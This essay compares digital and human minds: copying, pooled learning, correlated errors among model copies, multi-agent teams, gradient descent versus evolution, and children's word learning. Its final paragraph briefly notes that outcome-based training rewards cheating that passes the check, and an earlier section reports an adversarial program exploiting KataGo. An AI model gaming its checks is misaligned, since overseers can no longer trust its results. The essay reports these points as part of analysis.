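A mind with a high ratio of computation to communication can think far more than it can communicate. The brain handles about 10^14 synaptic signals a second by Cannell's estimate, and speech carries about 39 bits a second, so there are roughly 2.6 trillion signals for every bit spoken. An H100 chip can carry out about 10^15 operations a second and send about 3.6 × 10^12 bits a second to neighbouring chips, or about 280 operations for every bit sent. A synaptic signal is not equivalent to a chip operation, but that difference can't account for a gap of nearly ten billion times between the two ratios.

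Some of the gap exists because most of the brain's signals concern details a listener wouldn't want, such as the edges in a scene or the tension in a muscle. People also share much background knowledge, so a short sentence can refer to a complicated idea the listener already has. But it is much harder to pass on a skill the listener lacks. An expert surgeon, for example, can't compress years of practice into a few sentences.

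Making a mind copyable takes extra energy. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, explains that digital computers need a lot of power and precise manufacturing, but can run exactly the same model on different machines, so the model can outlast any of them. Engineers could save power with analog hardware that uses the quirks of each chip, as a brain does with its own cells. But what a model learned on one such chip might not work on another. The hardware Cannell considers most efficient could have this problem if it relied on such quirks. A designer may then have to choose between using less energy and making the mind easier to copy.

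### What deployed copies share

Hinton has also said that if one of 10,000 copies learned something, all the others would automatically know it. *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), an article in South Korea's OhmyNews, objects that chatbots don't work this way. Their weights stay fixed while people use them and change only when the developer releases a new version. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is rereading saved text from earlier conversations.

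Millions of conversations with an AI model can run on the same weights, so the copies share everything the model learned in training. In most systems in use, what one copy works out in a conversation reaches the others only if somebody saves it as text they can read or the developer uses the conversation in later training. A shared file of instructions is quick to distribute, but each copy has to read it again whenever it needs it.

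The article is less convincing on the problem of how servers could combine conflicting changes. Training examples conflict all the time, and training deals with this by averaging. Pooled learning from users is also possible on a small scale. In September 2025 the company behind Cursor, a program for writing code, said it updated its autocompletion model several times a day based on which suggestions users accepted or rejected. That task gives a clear signal within seconds, but it is much harder to tell from a conversation whether a model's legal advice was good.

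OhmyNews also doubts that copies on different machines do exactly the same thing, since small differences in rounding can change the results. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab put the same question to a model 1,000 times, with its random choice of words switched off, and got 80 different answers because the rounding depended on how many other requests the server was handling. After they rewrote the calculations to remove this effect, all 1,000 answers were identical, so exact repetition is possible, though users don't get it by default.

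### Sharing skills and joining minds

Sotala suggests that minds could exchange single skills as self-contained modules. Language models already have something similar. In 2021 Edward Hu and colleagues introduced a way to teach a model a new task by training a small set of added numbers while leaving the original weights unchanged. For GPT-3, this reduced the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Anyone with the same model can load the file to give it the skill, but the file doesn't work with a model of a different design.

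Different models can still learn from each other's answers through a method called distillation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to match the probabilities that a larger one gave for each possible answer. When the larger network is shown a handwritten 2, it may give a small probability to 3, and the small network can learn something about the shape of a 3 from this. In one test, the researchers trained the small network without any examples of 3s. It still recognised 98.6 per cent of them after they corrected its bias against answering "3". Probabilities carry far more information than the label "2" alone, but the small network still had to learn from examples, so distillation is closer to good teaching than to copying.

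Beyond the sharing of skills, Yudkowsky expected advanced AIs to exchange thoughts in the same form in which they think them. He suggested that the sharp line between a group and an individual might be peculiar to humans. *Living Together* supports this with an extreme case, in which a mind that could share all its thoughts would be "arguably no longer distinct" from the others. Sotala also mentions that minds might connect and more or less become one.

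The nearest human evidence on merging minds comes from split-brain patients. The two halves of the brain communicate mainly through a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres, which surgeons have sometimes cut to treat severe epilepsy. When experimenters showed an object only to the right half, many patients said they had seen nothing but could pick out the object with the left hand. Roger Sperry, who led much of this research, concluded that each half had a mind of its own. But in 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues described two patients who could report objects anywhere in view, by speaking or with either hand, although they couldn't compare objects on opposite sides. These cases suggest that a mind's unity depends partly on its internal connections, but they don't show how much communication would turn two minds into one.

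Yudkowsky's comparison of one human with six chimpanzees implies that spare hardware is better used for one bigger mind than for several small ones. This is hard to do with today's language models, because adding chips doesn't simply make a model bigger. The comparison is still a reason not to treat 350,000 copies as a substitute for a better mind, since adding more copies won't necessarily help if none of them can understand the problem.

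### Copies with one goal

Large groups of people struggle to work together even when they want the same thing. Sotala cites the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that each member of a large group has a reason to let the others do the work, because one person's effort makes little difference to a benefit that everyone receives. Companies spend money on supervision and bonuses partly to overcome this. Sotala thinks copies of a mind could avoid the problem if they had no self-interest and shared one set of goals. Bostrom calls such a group a "copy clan".

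Identical copies don't necessarily share a goal. If a selfish person were copied, each copy would want money for itself. Two copies have the same goal only if it doesn't depend on who benefits, such as curing a disease. Sotala's copied humans would need to accept being deleted as long as other copies survived, and many people would not. Copies of a language model also take on the aims in their instructions, so the same model can bargain for a buyer in one conversation and a seller in another.

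In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested groups of copies of the same AI model with a game in which a player could give up some resources so that another received twice as much. Everyone would be better off if all the players gave generously, but Vallinder and Hughes instructed each copy to increase its own total. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet copies gave much more than groups of GPT-4o copies and finished with far more resources. Being copies of the same model was therefore not enough to make players co-operate when each had its own score.

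Copies that share a goal have no incentive to cheat one another, but they still have to divide the work. Suppose ten of them start looking for a fault in a program with ten files. If they all reason the same way from the same information, they may all open the same file. If each picks a file at random, they will cover about 6.5 of the ten on average. To cover all ten at once, they need some way to assign the files. This is easy with ten files, but harder in research, where nobody knows in advance how to divide the work.

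### Shared mistakes

Copies of a mind also share its blind spots. In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person, and their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a good amateur player, learned the method and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Every copy of KataGo had the weakness, so a thousand copies voting on each move could have lost in the same way.

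The value of extra judges depends on how much their errors are alike. Suppose n judges each estimate a quantity, and the error of each has variance s². Let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The average of the judgements has variance

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding judges shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below s²r. Any number of them is therefore worth at most 1/r independent judges.

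| Correlation between errors (r) | Value of 10 judges | Value of 1,000 judges | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the errors of ten people had a correlation of 0.1, their average estimate would tend to be more accurate than that of a million equally accurate copies whose errors had a correlation of 0.5. The copies' average could still be better if each copy were much more accurate than a person. This comparison assumes that the judges share no bias, because averaging can't reduce an error that everyone makes in the same direction.

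METR's repeated tests of GPT-5 give a rough idea of how correlated the successes and failures of copies are. On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

- Half of all attempts would succeed, so the variance in results would be ½ × ½ = 1/4.
- Two attempts at the same task would both succeed with probability 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/4) = 5/12. If they were unrelated, the probability would be 1/4.
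- The difference, 1/6, is the covariance. Dividing it by the variance of 1/4 gives r = 2/3.

A million attempts by GPT-5 would then be about as informative as one and a half independent ones for judging whether such a task is possible. Some of this correlation comes from certain tasks being harder for everyone, so people's results would be correlated too. Copies are much more useful when somebody can recognise a correct answer, because then only one of them has to find it.

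Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect, so it is risky to rely on one model to catch another's mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

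Developers can make groups of models more varied by training them separately. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks from different random starting points. When the researchers averaged the networks' predictions, they correctly identified 61.1 per cent of slices of sound, compared with 58.9 per cent for a single network. Ten exact copies would have done no better than one. The researchers then distilled the ten into one network, which reached 60.8 per cent. Differences between separately trained minds can therefore improve a single mind, which can then be copied.

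### Teams of AI agents

Teams of language models have produced both large gains and large losses. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which one model plans a search and gives parts of it to several others. The system scored 90.2 per cent higher than a single agent on the company's own test. But it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on another test token use explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from extra computing rather than teamwork.

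Later that year, Yubin Kim and colleagues separated the effect of teamwork from the effect of extra tokens by giving single agents and teams equal numbers of tokens. On a financial analysis task, where agents could study revenue, costs and market conditions separately, teams with a coordinator did 80.9 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step changed what was possible next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Messages between the agents took up tokens that a single agent could use on the problem. Using a team also tended to help less when a single agent was already good at the task.

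These results come from 2025 models, and later ones may coordinate better. But people would probably show the same pattern, since they can divide up a library search more easily than a proof. The agents also communicated in text, without the direct sharing of thoughts that Yudkowsky had in mind, so the experiments don't show how well minds with that ability would work together.

### Do organisations already have these advantages?

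Organisations, which Joscha Bach counts as intelligent agents, have some of the advantages of copied minds. They can outlive their members, divide work among thousands of people and record what one employee learns in documents that others can read.

Companies are surprisingly bad at copying. Chad Syverson found in 2004 that within a typical narrow American manufacturing industry, plants near the top of the productivity range made almost twice as much from the same inputs as plants near the bottom, even though the weaker plants had good reason to imitate the stronger ones. In an experiment published in 2013, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave Indian textile factories free advice on standard management practices, such as keeping track of stock and recording defects. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year, although the practices had been common elsewhere for decades. Intel found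 copying so unreliable that it adopted a policy called "Copy Exactly!", which required new chip factories to reproduce an existing one down to small details of the equipment. Each factory still had to hire and train its own staff, whereas an organisation of digital minds could put a copy of its best worker in every branch on the first day.

A group of 350,000 copies would still have problems caused by its size. If each copy sent the others a report of only 100 tokens, every copy would have 35 million tokens to read, enough to fill a million-token context window 35 times. The copies would need something like managers, each summarizing the reports of a group. With 100 reports to a manager, three levels would be enough, but each summary would leave something out, so information would be lost on the way to the top, as it is in companies. Copies might write better summaries and read them faster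 than people do, and they would have less reason to hide bad news.

Human organisations also have an advantage that copies lack, because their members have different upbringings and training. A colleague often notices an error because she has made different mistakes from everyone else. Groupthink can waste that variety, but a group of copies has much less variety to begin with.

Bach's claim that AI would change organisations only in degree therefore seems too strong in the case of copying, since no company can make 9,000 copies of its best engineer in an afternoon. His argument about who would benefit is stronger. A company or government can run copies alongside its staff and have people check for mistakes that the copies share. It would then compete with other organisations that do the same, and people working without AI would be the weakest competitors.

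## Whether trained neural networks count as designed minds

Engineers can copy a model's weights exactly, but they didn't choose those weights and mostly can't explain them. In 2002, Yudkowsky contrasted natural selection with designers who understand each part of a mind and plan how the parts will fit together. Today's engineers choose a network's layout, its training material and the measure of success, but an automatic procedure called gradient descent sets the billions of weights that determine what the network does. Like natural selection, gradient descent works by small local steps without foresight, so the two might share some weaknesses.

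### How gradient descent works

A network starts with random weights and makes a prediction, and a formula scores the error. The procedure then calculates, for each weight, how quickly the error would change if that weight increased slightly. This rate is the slope for that weight, and the full set of slopes is the gradient. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that reduces the error:

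new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, which starts at 2. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the network predicts 4, and the squared error is 4. The slope of the squared error with respect to the weight is 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 = −8. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.4 to 2.4. The prediction becomes 4.8, and the squared error falls to 1.44. Training a language model makes this kind of adjustment to billions of weights at once, with the next token of a text as the right answer.

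### Compared with natural selection

An animal's survival depends on all its genes together and doesn't show which ones helped. For each batch of examples, gradient descent calculates how the error changes with each weight. In a model with 70 billion weights, calculating all these slopes takes about twice as much arithmetic as making the prediction. Finding them by changing one weight at a time would take 70 billion further predictions. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) simulated genomes that specify a brain's wiring. They used gradient descent even for the part that represented evolution, because it searched more efficiently than an evolutionary method.

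Gradient descent can also change every weight at every step, whereas a new mutation has to spread through a population. The difference is smaller for traits that many genes affect. Russell Lande showed in 1979 that, under simple assumptions, selection moves a population's average traits up the slope of fitness, as far as its existing genetic variation allows.

Changing everything at once isn't enough to cross a fitness valley, however. Let a and b, each between 0 and 1, measure how far two changes have gone, and suppose that

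benefit = 3ab − a − b

Either change alone lowers the score by 1, while both together raise it by 1. If both changes start at zero, both slopes are −1, so the procedure moves away from the improvement, as selection would. The slopes are both positive only when both changes are more than a third complete.

Large networks seem to have fewer of these traps. Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued in 2014 that when a network has very many weights and its progress stalls, changing the weights in some direction will usually still reduce the error. In 2018 Felix Draxler and colleagues found paths between separately trained image-recognition networks along which the error hardly rose. Training also uses random batches of examples, which can push a network past small obstacles.

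Engineers have an even larger advantage between training runs, because they can abandon a design completely. After 2017, most developers of language models replaced recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, with transformers, which process many words in parallel. They didn't need a series of working hybrids between the two designs, as a species would have. But they often choose designs by trial and error. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, tested several versions of one component and offered no explanation for why some worked better.

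If a designed mind is one whose makers can plan ahead and change several parts at once, trained neural networks qualify, but only in their overall structure and training. Nobody plans the circuits that form inside them. Yudkowsky's argument that designers can do what natural selection can't therefore applies to the choice of a transformer architecture, but much less to how the trained network represents a chess position or a moral rule.

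### Which advantages need an intelligible design

A model's speed depends on transistors, and copying it depends on exact digital storage. Nobody has to understand the weights to run a model quickly, copy it, or average what several copies have learned. Sotala thought that transferring skills between minds would depend partly on how easy the minds were to understand. He was too cautious, since developers can already give a model a new skill by loading a small file of extra weights, without knowing how the skill works.

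The advantages that depend on changing particular parts are more doubtful. Yudkowsky considered full configurability a definite strength of computer programs. A programmer can often change one line of an ordinary program and predict the result, but nobody can reliably find the weights behind a model's overconfidence and correct them without affecting anything else. Removing biases therefore depends largely on further training, which can introduce new ones. A designer who wants to give a model a new sense, such as one for computer code, can provide suitable data and a suitable network but can't be sure the sense will form.

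Trained neural networks would have only part of the self-improvement advantage. An AI that examined its own weights would find them as hard to understand as its makers do, but it could still write better training software and use it to produce a successor, as human engineers already do. This method is slower and less precise than the direct self-editing Yudkowsky had in mind, because each large change may require a new training run.

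### The human advantages of 2002

Yudkowsky also listed advantages that people had over machines. He was certain that people had the first four in the table over the AI of 2002. He thought they would probably have the others even over an AI built on foreseeable hardware.

| Human advantage in 2002 | How it stands now |
|---|---|
| Flexible general intelligence | Machines have much of it, but unevenly |
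| An enormous base of evolved complexity | Training produces complexity of a different kind |
| Years of experience in the real world | People still lead, since models learn mostly from records |
| 10^14 synapses working in parallel | People still lead; a trillion-weight model has a hundredth as many connections |
| More raw computing power than any machine | Gone |
| Hardware suited to recognising and completing patterns | Mostly gone |
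| More design work in the simpler levels of the mind | Uncertain |
| A long record as working minds | People still lead |

Yudkowsky treated each synaptic signal as roughly one arithmetic operation. If 10^14 synapses each handled 200 signals a second, the brain would carry out 2 × 10^16 operations a second. The fastest computer of 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator, performed about 3.6 × 10^13. In 2024 the American supercomputer El Capitan performed about 1.7 × 10^18, or 85 times Yudkowsky's figure for the brain.

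The brain's memory is now harder to match than its computing power. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a graphics chip of 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at low brain speeds, but had less than a thousandth of the memory required. About 1,000 chips could hold the network and run 1,000 copies of it at once, though each copy would use far more energy than a brain.

Modern AI chips have circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers, the main operation in a neural network, so recognising patterns no longer requires a computationally intensive imitation of neurons. But the brain's hardware also adjusts itself as it works, while a model's weights normally stay fixed after training.

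Gradient descent now automates much of the work on a mind's simpler levels, a job Yudkowsky thought too large for a programming team. Nobody has a common measure for comparing the results with evolution's, and such comparisons can quickly become outdated. Zador (2019) wrote in *A critique of pure learning* that artificial networks couldn't approach a four-year-old's abilities in language, reasoning or common sense, and that nobody could build a machine to load a dishwasher. Language models have since passed four-year-olds on most tests of language. In 2025 the company Figure released a video of a humanoid robot loading a dishwasher, though the video doesn't show how often the robot succeeds.

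People's long record still matters because language models have been in wide use only since 2022, and some faults, such as the weakness in KataGo, appear only when somebody looks for them.

### How many words a child needs

Children learn language from far fewer words than machines do. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained the model on more than 32 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 24 trillion words, or 240,000 times as many. The comparison is rough, because the tokens include computer code, mathematics and many languages, and the model knows about far more subjects than a 13-year-old.

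The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, makes the comparison fairer by limiting training data to 10 million or 100 million words. One of its tests, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports best scores of 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score nearly 90 per cent, and the combined answers of 20 people score 96 per cent. The models did worse on the rarer constructions that linguists use to argue that children have innate knowledge of grammar. To turn "the boy who is smiling is hungry" into a question, for example, a speaker has to move the second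 "is" to the front. Models trained on up to 50 million words were little better than chance at forming questions, whereas children have an adult-like command of grammar by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words.

The models also had an advantage that children don't have. Many went through their training text ten times, so a model limited to 100 million words of text could process a billion words during training.

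Wilcox (2025) views the first challenge more favourably, concluding that models can learn robust generalizations about language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet by humanlike means. This conclusion fits the results for common grammar but not for the rarer constructions. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some small models score about as well on BLiMP as one with 70 billion weights. But none of the small models matched people on a broader set of language tasks, and they did only slightly better than guessing on everyday knowledge.

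Progress has also been uneven. In the third challenge, no entry limited to 100 million words beat the best method from the year before. Many researchers tried putting the training text in a better order, but changes to the network or its training goal worked best. This is some evidence that being able to replace a design is valuable.

Realistic speech alone doesn't close the gap. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts of what children in 20 families heard and said. On a simple grammar test, one type of model averaged 55 per cent when trained on one family's transcripts and 67 per cent when trained on all 20. But its score on everyday knowledge stayed at 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The combined transcripts contained only 2.8 million tokens, much less than a child hears in three years, so more data might have helped.

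### Children get better at learning

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, offers a possible explanation for the gap. He analysed parents' repeated reports of which words 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say. In his model, κ measures how quickly the effect of experience grows. If a child hears words at a constant rate, doubling the child's age multiplies the odds of saying a particular word by 2^κ.

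With a κ of 1, each hour of speech has the same effect at any age, so doubling the age doubles the odds. Frank's estimates for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At the lowest estimate, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and the models' κ stayed close to 1. He suggests that children use the words and grammar they already know to work out new words, while their memory and processing speed also improve. The evidence that children's learning accelerates comes from fitting curves to parents' reports, and some of the acceleration may come from children getting better at speaking. Even so, the difference between children and the models is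 very large.

### What evolution supplied

Comparing how many words a child hears with how many tokens a model trains on may be unfair, because the child's brain comes from hundreds of millions of years of evolution while the model starts with random weights. Zador argues that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brains. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Deer mice dig burrows like those of their biological parents even when mothers of another species raise them.

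This reply is right that a newborn brain is not a blank slate, but the genome is too small to hold anything like a language model's training data. Shuvaev and colleagues put its capacity at about 10^9 bits, whereas listing every connection in the human cortex would take at least 10^15 bits. At about six bits per English word, the genome could encode roughly 170 million words if it had no other function, which is a tiny fraction of 24 trillion.

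Evolution must therefore have supplied mostly general rules for building a brain and learning from experience. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) describes the genome as a compressed code that development unpacks, with further information from the environment. A short rule can save a learner a lot of data. Suppose an answer depends on 30 yes-or-no facts. A learner with no idea how it depends on them might need an example of every combination, which is about a billion examples. If the learner knows that the answer copies one of the facts, five well-chosen examples are enough to find out which one.

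To test how much a compressed code could provide, Shuvaev and colleagues trained a small network to generate the weights of a larger one that recognised handwritten digits. The code was 322 times smaller than the network it produced, yet the larger network identified 94 per cent of digits before any training of its own, compared with about 98 per cent for a fully trained network. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) later found that compressed wiring could perform as well as directly trained wiring and resist noise better.

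However, a good start did not make the networks learn faster. In a harder test with colour photographs, they began with a higher score but then improved along the same curve as networks that started from nothing. This doesn't support Zador's claim that innate wiring explains rapid learning, but the researchers had selected the codes only for good performance at the start, whereas evolution also selects for fast learning.

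Children may also need fewer words because they can see what people are talking about. Vong (2025) found in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* that networks could learn to connect words with objects using video from cameras worn by three children. But *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input* (2024) concluded that existing ways of adding images to training did not reduce the amount of text a model needed. Blind children also learn language largely without difficulty, so sight can't be the main explanation.

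The evolutionary reply therefore explains part of the human advantage without removing it. A person still starts with a way of learning that needs much less data, and nobody has yet reproduced it. A designer would have to discover a similar method, but wouldn't have to repeat evolution's history to do so.

### Learning without forgetting

Large language models can learn quickly from information in a prompt. In 2020 OpenAI researchers told GPT-3 that to "farduddle" meant to jump up and down very fast, and it used the invented word correctly in a new sentence. But Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits behind this ability develop only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the BabyLM limit. The model also normally loses the word when the conversation ends.

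Training a model on new material can damage skills it learned earlier. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it rapidly lost the first. Gradient descent reduces the error on the current examples without protecting skills that those examples don't use.

Developers can mix old examples with the new ones, which takes extra computing, or they can restrict how far important weights move. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind did the latter in 2017 by adding a penalty to the error on the new task:

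total error = new error + (λ/2) × the sum of Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)² over all weights

Here wᵢ* is a weight's value after the old task, Fᵢ measures how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights that matter little to the old task can change freely. But the network has fewer free weights after each new task.

People forget too, but learning to add two doesn't make a child forget how to add one. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain avoids such forgetting by using two systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly enough to fit them in with older knowledge.

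The writer Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that models' inability to learn on the job is a major reason they can't replace most office workers. A new employee improves over months of feedback, while a model starts each task with the same weights and whatever notes it can read. Better notes and larger context windows reduce this disadvantage, but people are still better at building skill in a job without separate retraining.

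### What human text passes on

A language model gets most of its knowledge from human writing, which can also pass on human mistakes. A model trained to predict text gets the best score by reproducing errors as often as people make them. If 30 per cent of the texts that answer a question give a particular wrong answer, the best prediction assigns that answer a 30 per cent probability.

A model can still do better than the people it imitates. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. When it nearly always chose the move to which it assigned the highest probability, it played at a rating of about 1,500. To see why, suppose that 40 per cent of players find the best move in a position and the rest choose many different wrong ones. The best move is then the most common, and a model that always picks the most common move will outplay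 the average player. Picking the most common move doesn't correct mistakes that most players share.

Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023 that predicting text can be harder than writing it. A scientist can write down the result of an experiment after seeing it, but a model that predicts the result has to know something about how the world works. Human ability therefore doesn't set a strict upper limit on what a model could learn from human text. But the text contains few examples of reasoning beyond what people can do, and much of what experts know never gets written down.

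Self-play removes the need for human examples. When DeepMind developed AlphaGo Zero, it also trained a similar network to imitate expert human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the program that learned from self-play was playing better within a day of training.

Developers now use a related method for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it trained by rewarding correct answers, without giving it human solutions to copy at that stage. Its score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from about 16 to over 70 per cent. R1-Zero had started from a model trained on human text, so the method added to what the model had already learned from people's writing.

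Researchers disagree about how much new ability a model gains from training on checked answers. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that original models solved more problems than versions trained this way when allowed many attempts at each problem. The extra training seemed to make existing abilities more reliable. The same year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia found that longer training let a model solve some problems that its original version never solved in their tests.

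Training on outcomes shares a weakness with natural selection. Checking whether a final answer is correct gives at most one bit of information about an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long, much as survival gives one result for a whole animal. Ordinary training on text, by contrast, provides a right answer for every token. Training on outcomes also rewards anything that passes the check, including cheating. Where no automatic check exists, as with legal advice or the choice of a research question, developers usually rely on human judgements or on models trained to predict them, so the scoring can reintroduce human limits.
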